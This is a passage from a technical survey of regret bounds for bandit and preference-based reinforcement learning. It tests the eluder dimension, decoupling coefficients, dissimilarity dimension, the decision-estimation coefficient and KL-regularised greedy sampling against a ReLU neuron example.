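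The closest result for networks is by Verma and colleagues (2025), who study duels with very wide networks. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report its regret bound as order κ·d̃·√T, where d̃ is an effective dimension. Networks this wide behave like kernel methods with fixed features, so the result has little bearing on networks whose features change during training. If d̃ grew as fast as the worst-case information gain of the corresponding ReLU kernel, the bound for a network with 20 inputs would be of order T^1.45, which is trivial. The bound can be much better if the inputs that occur have a simpler structure.

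### Putting the ReLU neuron into the bound

The generic regret bound for optimism is εT + C·D + 4√(D·β·T), where C is again the range of the rewards. The results below come from direct calculation, not from a published theorem.

With the usual choice ε = 1/T, the neuron's caps give

D ≥ 2·(T/2)^((d−1)/2).

For d = 3 the right side is exactly T, and for larger d it grows faster than T. In both cases C·D is at least C·T, the most any learner can lose in T rounds, so the bound is trivial at every horizon when the neuron has three or more inputs. For d = 2 there are only about √(2T) caps, so the argument doesn't rule out a useful bound.

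The same happens with preferences. If each duel compares the centre of a cap with the zero input, the reward difference equals the cap reward. For a bound stated in win probabilities, the caps must be about four times as tall, because the logistic curve has slope 1/4 at zero. At scale 1/K there are at least about 2·(K/8)^((d−1)/2) independent duels. For d = 3 this lower bound is K/4, so √(D·K) is still proportional to K.

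### Tuning the scale

The generic bound lets the learner choose the scale ε, so it can use a larger one. The Lipschitz argument for bounded networks gives a dimension of order ε^(−d). By the earlier calculation, the best scale then gives regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). For d = 20, average regret reaches 0.1 after about 10²² rounds, ignoring constants. With the constants from the two proofs, β = 20 and weights of length at most 2, it takes about 10⁵⁸ rounds.

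A learner could get the same rate without knowing that the reward is a neuron, by cutting the ball into about ε^(−d) small cells and treating each cell as a separate action. Standard methods for finitely many actions would then have regret of order √(ε^(−d)·T), plus εT for the variation within cells, which is the same trade-off. No algorithm has a better exponent for arbitrary Lipschitz rewards. This follows from the same search argument as for the Matérn kernel, with narrow cones in place of smooth bumps.

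With this bound, the only property of the network that the theorem uses is its Lipschitz constant. If a sharper bound showed that the neuron's dimension is no larger than the number of caps, the exponent would fall to (d + 1)/(d + 3), and average regret would reach 0.1 after about 3 × 10¹¹ rounds for d = 20, ignoring constants. The exponent could not fall much further, because every algorithm has regret of at least order T^((d−3)/(d−1)) on this class.

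### Duels and the number of coordinates

The bound seems to get worse for duels, since a pair of inputs has 2d coordinates. With an eluder dimension of order ε^(−2d), the regret bound is of order T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). For d = 20, the bound on average regret would reach 0.1 only after about 10⁴² rounds.

A more careful count removes the doubling. We divide the ball into N small cells and treat each pair in an eluder sequence as a link between the cells containing its two inputs. We then place the pairs one at a time, in sequence order, into 4k bins. A pair can go into a bin only if the pairs already there do not connect its two cells by a path of k or fewer links.

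1. Suppose a new pair fits in no bin. Then there are 4k separate paths between its two cells. The squared changes in f − g over all earlier pairs sum to at most ε′², so along some path they sum to at most ε′²/(4k). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the changes along that path add up to at most ε′/2.
2. The path also moves between inputs within at most k + 1 cells. If each cell has diameter at most ε/(4L(k + 1)), these moves change f − g by at most another ε/2. The total is at most ε′, so the new pair is not a surprise.
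3. Every surprise therefore fits in some bin. A network of links between N cells with no loop of 2·log₂N or fewer links, rounded up, has at most 2N links. Choosing k to be about 2·log₂N limits the whole sequence to 8kN pairs.

The number of cells is of order (k/ε)^d, so the dimension for duels is also of order ε^(−d), up to powers of log(1/ε). The regret exponent for duels is then (d + 1)/(d + 2), the same as for direct rewards.

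### Why counting parameters is not enough

A neuron with 20 inputs has only 21 parameters, and changing each by at most δ changes the output by at most about 5.5δ. A general theorem that bounded the eluder dimension by the number of parameters would therefore imply that the neuron's eluder dimension is small.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, appears to rely on such a theorem. The paper concerns games in which the learner cannot see the full state and the opponent adapts to its policy. In the June 2026 version, one proposition bounds the eluder dimension for models that are Lipschitz in their parameters and have finite covering numbers. Its proof sketch claims that the eluder dimension of a class is at most of order

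(number of parameters) × log(1/ε),

and attributes this to Russo and Van Roy.

The claim is false for general classes. For the neuron at ε = 0.01, the formula gives a dimension of about 97, ignoring the constant, but the caps give a lower bound of 3 × 10¹⁶. The formula describes the logarithm of the covering number, which belongs in the confidence radius β. Hanneke's upper bound on the eluder dimension contains the covering number itself, which is exponentially larger.

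The proposition's conclusions concern only finite tables, linear models and low-rank models, so the neuron does not refute them. A revised version of the paper proves them differently. In that proof, each function is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Av, where A is the difference between two models' matrices and v depends on the query. The proof fixes the signs of these entries at each surprise. With fixed signs, the sum is linear in A, and at every other query the absolute value of this linear expression is at most the true sum, so the determinant argument for linear rewards applies. If the matrices A lie in a p-dimensional space, the eluder dimension is at most of order p·log(1/ε), with the matrix sizes inside the logarithm.

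The revised proof depends on p, which can be much larger than the number of parameters. Arora notes that a model whose matrix is a product of two unknown factors can have differences that fill the whole space of matrices, in which case the stated bounds fail. He adds a condition that excludes such models. Networks also multiply the weights of successive layers, and even one ReLU neuron produces functions that cannot all be written as linear combinations of the same finite list of features.

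Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(D·T), using an ordinary bandit problem with D separate actions. The dependence on D is therefore necessary for some class of dimension D, but not every such class is this hard. The neuron without a bias, for example, is easier when the learner can try every direction.

### What "general" means

Chen and colleagues accurately describe their function classes as general sets that may be parametric or nonparametric, and their theorem holds for neural networks. But a √(D·T) bound is informative only when D is well below T. Researchers have proved this mostly for finite tables and for functions that are linear in known features, possibly with an increasing link. It also holds for kernel classes whose eigenvalues shrink quickly and for some very nonlinear classes, such as parity functions.

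The word "finite" can mislead in the same way. Yang and colleagues assume that the reward differences have finite eluder dimension, but this is true of every network with bounded weights and inputs. It would be restrictive to assume that the dimension grows slowly as the scale shrinks, and the neuron would not satisfy that assumption.

The theorems also assume that the class contains the true reward function. This is hard to believe for a linear class with a few hand-picked features, which is one reason to use a neural network. But enlarging the class never lowers its eluder dimension, so the bound for a class rich enough to make the assumption plausible may be too large to use.

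The theorems are still valuable. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier theory for preference-based reinforcement learning covered only problems with a small, finite number of states and actions. Their single proof covers both linear and logistic preferences, and they extend it to comparisons among more than two trajectories. It also gives a regret bound for any new class found to have a small dimension, without a new algorithm. The proofs identify two dimensions that have to be small, one for comparisons between whole trajectories and one for state changes. For the neuron with a bias, the exponential dimension reflects a search that no algorithm can avoid.

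Even a linear class can be too large for a realistic amount of feedback. Sekhari and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT with only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. Suppose the learner freezes a network and fits a linear reward to d of its internal features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret bound of d√T after T comparisons improves on the trivial bound of T only if d is below √T, which is about 173 for 30,000 comparisons. With 4,096 features, the learner would need about 17 million comparisons.

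## Other complexity measures tested on the same neuron

Since 2021, researchers have proposed several other measures that bound regret for general reward classes. Some are far smaller than the eluder dimension on easy problems, but none can be small for the ReLU neuron with a bias.

Suppose a theorem bounds regret by √(M·β·T) for every true reward in the class, where M is the new measure and β is a log covering number. On the neuron, every algorithm has expected regret of at least εT/2 for all T up to (2ε)^(−(d−1)/2), so M must be at least ε²T/(4β) for each such T. With d = 20, ε = 0.01 and β = 100, the largest such T makes M at least 3.5 × 10⁹. A different power of M in the theorem would change this number, but M would still grow exponentially with d.

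A better measure can only help on problems easier than this one. The earlier examples provide three tests: the neuron without a bias when every direction is available, contexts with a few actions each, and the hidden prize with 20 informative arms.

### The decoupling coefficient

Thompson sampling draws a function f at random from the learner's current beliefs and plays a_f, the best action under f. Its regret depends on how much f overestimates the action that f itself selected. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with the error of f at an action that a second, independent draw g selected. The *decoupling coefficient* is the smallest K such that, for every distribution over the class,

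( average of f(a_f) − f\*(a_f) )² ≤ K · average of ( f(a_g) − f\*(a_g) )²

whenever the average on the left is positive. Zhang's own definition has an extra parameter μ, and choosing the best μ gives this form.

With K actions, the coefficient is at most K for any reward class. Let p(a) be the probability that a is the best action under a random draw. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, action a contributes at most √p(a) times the root-mean-square error at a to the average on the left. Applying it again to the sum over the K actions gives the factor K.

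Zhang shows that ordinary Thompson sampling can still fail. Suppose action 1 has reward 0.5 and action 2 has reward 1, and the other N − 1 functions in the class assign the same reward to action 1 but at most 0.4 to action 2. Under a uniform prior, the learner draws the true function with probability 1/N. If it draws any other function, it plays action 1, which reveals nothing about which function is true, so it loses 0.5 in each of the first N or so rounds.

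*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* fixes this by giving extra weight to functions that predict high best rewards on past contexts. For a class of N functions, Zhang proves that its expected regret is at most

4·√((K + 2)·T·ln N).

In the earlier two-action problem, with 8.7 million well-separated contexts, K is at most 2 and ln N is about 16. After 8.7 million rounds the bound is about 94,000, while an optimistic learner can lose 437,000. The bound also holds when rewards are noisy.

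The coefficient can be small even with infinitely many actions. Zhang considers rewards of the form ⟨w(x), φ(x, a)⟩, where φ lists K known features of the context x and action a, and the weights w(x) can depend on the context in any way. The coefficient is again at most K, as long as the predicted rewards are bounded below. If a neural network with p parameters computes w(x), p affects the regret bound only through the size of the class, and the bound is of order √(K·p·T) up to logarithms. But the reward must be linear in φ, which rules out a neuron that takes the action as its input.

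For that neuron with a bias, let f\* = 0 and draw f uniformly from n caps of height ε, each centred outside the others. Every f overestimates the reward of its own best action by ε. At the best action of an independently drawn g, f is zero unless f = g, which has probability 1/n. The inequality becomes ε² ≤ K·ε²/n, so K is at least n, which is 3 × 10¹⁶ for d = 20 and ε = 0.01. The class also contains caps of every smaller height, and their number grows without limit as the height shrinks. Zhang's definition has no accuracy scale to exclude them, so K is infinite. Zhang notes that K could depend on μ, which would then act as a scale.

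### Comparing each function with past actions

Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the independent draw with the learner's own history. For a bandit problem, take any sequence of functions f₁, …, f_T and let aₜ be the best action under fₜ. The *online decoupling coefficient* is the smallest K for which

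Σₜ ( fₜ(aₜ) − f\*(aₜ) ) ≤ μ·Σₜ Σ_{s<t} ( fₜ(a_s) − f\*(a_s) )² + K/(4μ).

The double sum measures how badly each function fits the actions before it. If the inequality holds for all μ up to 1, the paper's sampling algorithm has regret of order √(K·κ·T) + K for rewards in a fixed range, where κ is the logarithm of the class's size or a similar quantity.

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *GEC*, remove μ. Their *generalised eluder coefficient* is the smallest D for which the same left side is at most

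√( D·Σₜ Σ_{s<t} ( fₜ(a_s) − f\*(a_s) )² ) + 2√(D·T) + ε₀T,

where ε₀ is a small scale such as 1/T. This leads quickly to a regret bound for optimism, because the left side is then at least the regret and the confidence set keeps each inner sum below about β. The regret is therefore at most √(D·β·T) plus the two smaller terms. For problems with H steps per episode, Zhong and colleagues obtain regret of order √(D·H·T·log|F|) with a version of Feel-Good Thompson Sampling. Their results include problems where the learner cannot observe the full state.

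Both coefficients are exponential for the neuron with a bias. If each fₜ is a new cap, it fits the rewards of all earlier actions perfectly and overestimates the reward of its own action by ε. After n rounds the left side is εn and the double sum is zero, so D must be at least about ε²n/4, or 7 × 10¹¹ in the usual example.

Using the history also loses the advantage of having few actions. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) defines both decoupling coefficients, one for each of two versions of the algorithm. Zhang's version adds up the predicted best rewards over all past contexts, and its analysis uses the first coefficient. The other version rewards optimism only about the current context, and its analysis uses the online coefficient.

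In the two-action problem, the first coefficient is at most 2. For the second, let the contexts arrive one by one and let fₜ be the cap at the t-th context. This cap overestimates the risky action by 0.1 there and makes no error on earlier contexts. With μ = 1, K must be at least 0.4·T, which reaches 3.5 million. A learner that favours functions with a high reward in the current context, as UCB does, tends to take the risky action in every new context. Optimism about past contexts gives no extra weight to a cap where no context has yet appeared.

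### Judging a function by its own best action

The new measures do better on a neuron without a bias. The long eluder sequence for this neuron uses only actions in a slice of the sphere, and the weight vectors that produce the caps there have their best actions outside that slice. The decoupling coefficients and the generalised eluder coefficient compare a function's error at its own best action with its errors at the best actions of other functions, so this sequence does not make them large.

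The bounds below come from direct calculation, not from a published theorem. When the weight vectors have unit length and every unit vector is an available action, the best action under θ is θ itself, with reward 1. We draw θ and θ′ independently from any distribution on the sphere.

1. The average of ⟨θ, θ′⟩² is at least 1/d, because a d-dimensional space has only d perpendicular directions over which to spread the vectors.
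2. Since |⟨θ, θ′⟩| is at most 1, it is at least as large as its square, so its average is also at least 1/d.
3. The average of ⟨θ, θ′⟩ is the squared length of the mean vector, so it cannot be negative. The positive values therefore make up at least half of the average in step 2, and the average of relu(⟨θ, θ′⟩) is at least 1/(2d).

If the true reward is zero at all these actions, the average squared error is at least 1/(4d²). The overestimate is 1, so K = 4d² is enough. For d = 20, this is 1,600, while the eluder dimension is at least 7.6 × 10¹². When the true reward is not zero at these actions, a longer version of the calculation gives a bound of order d³ for Zhang's coefficient. Grouping the rounds by the true reward of the action played extends the argument to the online coefficients, and the bounds remain polynomial in d up to logarithmic factors.

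The usual bounds on these coefficients would not show this. Zhong and colleagues bound theirs by 2H·log T times the *Bellman eluder dimension*, a version of the eluder dimension for errors in predicted future reward. That dimension is exponential for this neuron because it allows one function to cause a surprise at another function's best action. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) similarly uses a generalised eluder dimension to bound its version of the decoupling coefficient for general classes.

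### The dissimilarity dimension

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, also evaluate functions at their own best actions, but they count the length of a sequence, as the eluder dimension does. Let α be the reward the learner is aiming for. The *dissimilarity dimension* at scale ε is the largest n for which there are functions f₁, …, fₙ, actions a₁, …, aₙ and a number c ≤ α − ε such that

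- fᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ α for every i, and
- |fⱼ(aᵢ) − c| ≤ ε/√n whenever i comes before j.

Each action looks good under its own function, and every later function gives it nearly the same poor reward c. If n is the largest value of the dimension over all scales of at least 1/T, Brukhim and colleagues prove that an optimistic least-squares learner has regret of at most

1 + 12·n^(5/4)·√(β·T),

where β bounds the squared error on past actions and is usually of the order of a log covering number.

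The dissimilarity dimension is at most nine times the eluder dimension at a slightly smaller scale, and it can be much smaller. In one example, the actions lie on a circle, and each function is linear on the half that contains its best action. On the other half, the function is zero except at N points, where its values can be any combination of ε and −ε. Those points make the eluder dimension at least N, but the dissimilarity dimension is at most 16 because they are never the best actions.

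For linear rewards, the dissimilarity dimension is at most 4d + 3, without the log(1/ε) factor in the eluder dimension. The regret bound is still weaker because of the power 5/4. With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying √(βT) is about 3,000, compared with 137 in the eluder bound. Brukhim and colleagues leave open whether a smaller power is possible.

On the neuron with a bias, the caps meet the definition exactly, with α = ε and c = 0, so this dimension is also at least 3 × 10¹⁶. Brukhim and colleagues state a lower bound of (2ε)^(−d/2), which has the same extra half power as Li and colleagues' formula. They also prove an upper bound of (4/√ε)^d for any fixed bias. For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10³², much less than the 5 × 10⁷⁰ that the Lipschitz argument gives for the eluder dimension. But the regret calculation raises this bound to the power 5/4, which cancels the gain.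 With the best choice of scale, it gives regret of order T^(26/27), compared with T^(21/22) from the Lipschitz argument.

Without a bias, the dimension at α = 1 is at most (2d + 3)², or 1,849 for d = 20. Each aᵢ must equal its own weight vector θᵢ. If c is more than ε/√n, all the inner products are positive and nearly equal, and the bound for linear rewards applies. Otherwise, the inner products between different vectors are at most 2/√n, and the calculation for the decoupling coefficient limits how many of these vectors can exist. With β = 20, the resulting regret bound improves on the trivial one after about 4 × 10¹¹ rounds, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁵ for the eluder bound. The smaller number is polynomial in d, but still far more than the few thousand exploratory rounds that a simple learner needs.

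### The decision-estimation coefficient

All the measures so far assume that the learner plays actions that some plausible function considers best. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which allows any choice of actions. Let f̂ be the learner's current estimate of the reward function. For a plain bandit problem, one version of the DEC is

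dec_γ = min over p, max over f, of the average of [ max f − f(a) − γ·( f(a) − f̂(a) )² ],

where a is drawn from p. This is the value of a game. The learner chooses a distribution p over actions, and then an adversary chooses the true reward f to make the regret large. The adversary pays γ for each unit of squared error that the learner's actions would reveal.

The original definition measures the revealed error by the Hellinger distance between the probability distributions of what the learner would observe. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (Chen, Mei and Bai, 2022) uses squared differences for mean rewards, as in the formula above.

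A regret bound follows directly. If the learner plays the minimising p in each round, its expected regret in that round is at most dec_γ plus γ times the expected squared error. Taking the largest DEC over all possible estimates f̂ and summing gives

Regret ≤ T·dec_γ + γ·E,

where E is the total squared error. The one-round calculation for SquareCB was a bound of this kind and shows that dec_γ is at most K/γ for K actions, whatever the reward class.

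**The neuron with a bias.** Let f̂ be zero and let the true reward be a cap of height ε around a uniformly random direction. Any given action lies in the cap with probability at most 1/N, where N = 2·(2ε)^(−(d−1)/2). So whatever p the learner chooses, it earns at most ε/N on average and reveals an average squared error of at most ε²/N. The worst cap is at least as bad as the average one, and therefore

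dec_γ ≥ ε·( 1 − (1 + γε)/N ).

If the class consists of exactly N non-overlapping caps, playing their centres with equal probability makes this an equality. The DEC stays above ε/2 until γ is about N/(2ε), or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for d = 20 and ε = 0.01. With E = 100, the regret bound cannot improve on the trivial bound εT until T reaches N·E/ε², about 3 × 10²² rounds.

For the neuron without a bias, the DEC is at most 2d/γ when γ is at least 2d. The learner can achieve this bound by playing a random coordinate direction or its opposite with probability q, and otherwise playing the estimated weight vector θ̂.

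1. If the true vector is θ, playing θ̂ costs at most 1 − ⟨θ, θ̂⟩, which equals ‖θ − θ̂‖²/2. An exploratory action costs at most 1.
2. The rewards of a direction and its opposite differ by the corresponding component of θ. The exploratory actions therefore reveal an average squared error of at least q·‖θ − θ̂‖²/(4d).
3. With q = 2d/γ, the adversary's payment is at least as large as the cost of playing θ̂. Only the cost of exploring remains, which is at most 2d/γ.

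The logarithm of this class's size is of order d, so E can be of order d·log T even with noisy rewards. The best choice of γ then gives regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for linear rewards.

**Informative arms.** In the problem with one prize among N = 2²⁰ arms, 20 extra arms reveal the binary digits of the winning arm's number. If the estimated winner is wrong, the reward of at least one extra arm differs from its estimate by ½. Playing a random extra arm with probability q therefore gives an average squared error of at least q/80. Setting q = 80/γ bounds the DEC by 80/γ, regardless of the eluder dimension.

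The other measures stay at about N in this problem because no informative arm is the best action under any function. The general definition of the generalised eluder coefficient takes an exploration rule as an input, so this coefficient can be lower, but only if someone chooses a suitable rule in advance.

| Measure | Neuron with a bias | Neuron without a bias, all directions available | K actions per context | One prize among N arms, with informative arms |
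|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension | Exponential in d | Exponential in d | Can be exponential in d | About N |
| Decoupling coefficient | Infinite | Polynomial in d | At most K | About N |
| Online decoupling coefficient | Exponential in d | Polynomial in d | Can be exponential in d | About N |
| Dissimilarity dimension | Exponential in d | At most (2d + 3)² | Defined without contexts | About N |
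| DEC | Near ε until γ is exponential in d | At most 2d/γ | At most K/γ | At most 80/γ |

### Where the DEC falls short

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that the DEC both limits how well any algorithm can do and determines how much to explore. The upper and lower bounds do not fully match because only the upper bound contains the estimation error E. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that the lower-bound proofs compare only two models at a time, so they cannot capture the difficulty of estimating many parameters at once. For the neuron without a bias, the upper bound is of order d√T, but a DEC of order d/γ can give a lower bound of at most order √(dT).

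*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows another gap between the upper and lower bounds. The earlier lower bound on expected regret used only models close to a reference model, and this smaller class can be much easier than the whole class. The paper uses a constrained version of the DEC, which limits the information revealed instead of penalizing it. The upper bound still includes the estimation error, but this hardly matters for the caps, since a factor of 100 is small next to N.

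The DEC is also hard to compute. Zhong and colleagues note that the general algorithm has to solve a complicated minimax problem. For a neural network, the adversary's part alone is a search over all the network's weights for the worst reward function. The neuron without a bias was manageable because symmetry suggested a good strategy. Posterior sampling is simpler to state, but Dann and colleagues know of no provably efficient way to sample from the distribution their algorithm uses.

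Larger networks that can reproduce the caps are no easier by this measure, because adding functions to a class cannot lower its DEC or its eluder dimension.

### No dimension of the usual kind can work

The informative arms are a special case of a general obstacle. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) considers every dimension with the *finite character* property. A dimension has this property if, whenever it is at least n, a finite set of actions and the values that functions in the class take there are enough to prove it. The VC dimension and the eluder dimension both have this property.

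The proof takes any class whose dimension is at least n and chooses an action outside the finite set of actions that establishes this bound. It then changes that action's reward to encode the location of the best action. The values on the finite set don't change, so the dimension is still at least n. But without noise, the learner needs only one query to read the code and another to try the encoded action. If the second reward is lower than the first, the first action was the best. The dimension can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the problem is trivial.

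The theorem concerns the number of queries needed to find a good action when rewards are exact. It allows such a dimension to give a valid upper bound on regret, but a large value cannot prove that a problem is hard. The argument does not apply to the DEC, because the DEC's minimum runs over all actions, including the one with the code. However, the 2025 paper reports that the DEC's upper and lower bounds can be arbitrarily far apart, and cites work by Hanneke and Wang showing that the DEC does not characterise which noisy bandit problems are learnable.

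Noise can make the code unreadable. The same paper gives classes where one exact query is enough, but no number of queries is enough with Gaussian noise of variance 1. In another of its examples, finding a function that fits the data is easy and two queries identify the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find that action unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

According to the 2025 paper, Hanneke and Yang constructed a reward class in 2023 whose learnability depends on the size of the continuum, the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) do not determine where that size falls among the infinite cardinals, so they can neither prove nor disprove that the class is learnable.

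This does not affect networks with bounded weights and inputs. They are Lipschitz, so searching a fine grid always finds a nearly optimal action. The open question is how many rounds they require.

### Versions for preference feedback

Both approaches extend to comparisons. Chen, Mei and Bai define a preference-based DEC and give an algorithm with upper and lower bounds in terms of that DEC. They say their framework unifies earlier results on duels, problems with finitely many states and actions, and linear mixtures of known models.

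*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) adapts the decoupling argument to duels. With direct rewards, the term that encourages optimism does not depend on the action played, so the proof only has to decouple the prediction error. In a duel, regret involves two actions and the optimism term depends on them too, so the proof has to decouple that term as well.

For the two neurons, we can repeat the DEC calculations with win probabilities in place of rewards and average regret for the pair. A duel can test two caps at once, but a cap of height ε changes a win probability by only about ε/4. Each duel therefore reveals an average squared error of at most ε²/(8N), and

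dec_γ ≥ ε·( 1 − (1 + γε/8)/N ).

The DEC now stays above ε/2 until γ is about 4N/ε, eight times as long as with direct rewards.

Without a bias, the learner can explore by comparing a coordinate direction with its opposite. The difference between their rewards is one component of θ, and the logistic curve has slope at least 0.197 over the possible differences. The same strategy as before then gives a DEC of at most 13d/γ, compared with 2d/γ for direct rewards. Learning from preferences therefore raises the DEC bound by a constant factor, and the regret bound is still of order d√T up to logarithms.

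## Guarantees measured against a reference policy

Every algorithm measured against the best action fails on the hidden cap, so one remedy is to measure the learner against something else. That could be a local maximum, or only the policies close to a *reference policy* π_ref. When developers fine-tune a language model, π_ref is the model they start from, which gives every possible reply to a prompt some probability. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nearly all training of language models on human preferences uses an objective that keeps the policy close to π_ref.

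### The regularised objective

For a policy π that chooses action a with probability π(a), the objective is

J(π) = average of [ R(a) − (1/η)·log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) ],

where a is drawn from π. With prompts, the average also runs over prompts. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence* KL(π, π_ref). It is zero if the two policies are equal, and it grows as π favours actions that π_ref rarely takes. The number η is the *inverse temperature*. A small η keeps the learner close to π_ref, and as η grows the objective approaches the plain reward. *Regularised regret* adds up, over all rounds, how far J of the learner's policy falls below the highest possible J.

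The best policy has an explicit formula, known as the *Gibbs policy*:

π\*(a) = π_ref(a)·e^(ηR(a)) / Z, where Z is the average of e^(ηR(a)) under π_ref.

To check this, solve the formula for R(a) and substitute it into the objective. The result is

J(π) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π, π\*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest at π = π\*, where it equals (1/η)·log Z.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and B. Then e^(ηR(a)) and Z both lie between 1 and e^(ηB), and so

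e^(−ηB) ≤ π\*(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ e^(ηB).

This *density-ratio bound* holds for every reward function with that range, whether it is linear or a deep network. The bound depends only on the product ηB, so B is 1 from here on unless stated otherwise. With η = 5, the best policy makes any action at most about 148 times as likely as π_ref does.

### The cap under a uniform reference

Suppose the actions are all unit vectors in 20 dimensions and π_ref chooses among them uniformly. The reward is zero unless an action's inner product with an unknown unit vector u exceeds 0.9, and it is scaled to reach its maximum of 1 at u.

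By the same area estimate as before, the cap has probability p of at most ½·0.19^(9.5), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Z is therefore at most 1 + p·(e^η − 1), and the highest possible value of J is at most

p·(e^η − 1)/η,

which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for η = 5. A learner that ignores all feedback and always samples from π_ref has J of at least 0, so its regularised regret over a million rounds is at most about 2. Its ordinary regret is almost a million.

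Finding the cap is still just as hard, but doing so barely improves the objective. A policy that plays only inside the cap has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least log(1/p), about 16.5. At η = 5, the KL penalty is therefore at least 3.3, while the reward is at most 1. The cap begins to matter only when η is near 16.5.

More generally, concentrating on a group of actions with reference probability q is worthwhile only if the extra reward exceeds log(1/q)/η. Since the extra reward is at most 1, q must be greater than e^(−η). A learner that samples from π_ref will draw an action from such a group within about e^η tries on average.

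### Greedy sampling

Regularisation also reduces the loss from small errors in the predicted rewards. Under the plain objective, a small error can make the learner choose a worse action, with a loss about as large as the error. A Gibbs policy changes gradually with the predicted rewards, so if the predictions are off by at most a small e, the loss in J is at most about ηe²/2. For an error of 0.01 at η = 5, that is at most about 0.00025.

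*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) used this to show that the number of samples needed for accuracy ε can grow like 1/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε². Its two-stage method needs on the order of

max(η²D², η/ε)·log N

samples, where log N is a log covering number and D measures how well π_ref covers the possible actions. For small ε, a lower bound of order η·log N/ε shows that the second term is necessary. There is no eluder dimension here, but D can be large if π_ref rarely takes some actions.

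Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse an even simpler learner. In each round it fits the rewards by least squares and samples from the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward, with no bonus for uncertainty. For a class of N functions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ its regularised regret is of order

η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

Neither the eluder dimension nor the number of actions appears in the bound, although the theorem assumes a finite number of actions. The proof has three steps.

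1. The regularised regret in round t is at most η times the average squared error of the fitted reward, where the average is over the actions of some Gibbs policy.
2. Least squares keeps the total squared error under all past policies below a constant times log(NT/δ). Past policies are Gibbs policies too, so by the density-ratio bound no action is more than e^(2η) times as likely under the policy in step 1 as under any of them. The squared error in round t is therefore at most of order e^(2η)·log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).
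3. The sum of 1/(t − 1) over T rounds is about log T.

Here every past policy gave the next action a reasonable chance, whereas an eluder bound has to cover a next action unlike any the learner has tried. The argument requires contexts drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover contexts that an adversary chooses.

The constants in the proof's explicit bound are large. On the cap problem with η = 5 and log N = 100, T must reach about 3 × 10¹⁶ before the bound falls below the regret of always sampling from π_ref.

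### What optimism adds

The algorithm in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, which Wang and colleagues call K-UCB, adds an optimistic bonus to the fitted reward before forming the Gibbs policy. Its regularised regret is of order η·D·log(NT/δ), which is no longer exponential in η but again depends on the eluder dimension. D now stands for a version of that dimension that adds up the sizes of surprises instead of counting them.

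For the caps, D is at least 8.7 million when T is large. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller than the optimistic bound when e^(2η)·log T is below D. For ten billion rounds, this holds for η up to about 6. At such values of η, the optimistic bound is large because of millions of caps that hardly affect the objective.

Wang and colleagues compare the two algorithms over 5,000 rounds on a small problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. Greedy sampling has much lower regret for small and moderate η, and K-UCB does better when η is large, which agrees with the predicted trade-off. With only five functions in the class, the experiment doesn't test what happens when the eluder dimension is huge. The explicit greedy bound is also too loose to explain the results, since even at η = 0.5, the smallest value they tried, it is nearly 29,000.

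### Greedy sampling with duels

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) had already shown that greedy sampling achieves logarithmic regularised regret with preference feedback. In each duel, one action comes from the learner's current policy and the other from π_ref. The paper's bounds contain an eluder dimension, which Wang and colleagues remove in their analysis of the same algorithm.

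Under the Bradley–Terry model, their bound has the same order as with direct rewards. Rewards between 0 and 1 keep κ near 5, so it disappears into the constant. For general preferences, with regret again measured against the strongest opponent, the bound is of order

η·e^(3η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

They read the earlier factor in the 2025 proof as η·e^(3η) + η³·e^(9η), multiplied by the eluder dimension. At η = 2, the part that depends on η falls from about 500 million to about 800.

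Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential in η for their bilinear model by assuming that the learner has an exploration policy whose actions cover every direction of the feature space. The learner uses this policy to choose one side of each duel. The coverage constant 1/C replaces the exponential. It is at least d, and it can be much larger if some directions are hard to reach. Their proof works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, so the fast rate is not specific to the KL divergence.

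### Coverability

The greedy proof uses π_ref as a fixed distribution that gives every action a reasonable share of the probability that any relevant policy could give it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can be enough for such a distribution to exist, even if the learner doesn't know it. For a single-step problem, the *coverability* of a set Π of policies is

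C_cov = min over μ, max over π in Π and actions a, of π(a)/μ(a),

where μ ranges over all probability distributions on the actions.

C_cov also equals the sum, over all actions, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives each action, which is easier to calculate. Choosing μ in proportion to these probabilities makes every ratio at most their sum. No μ can make the largest ratio smaller than this sum, because each of these probabilities is at most the largest ratio times μ(a), and the values of μ(a) add up to 1.

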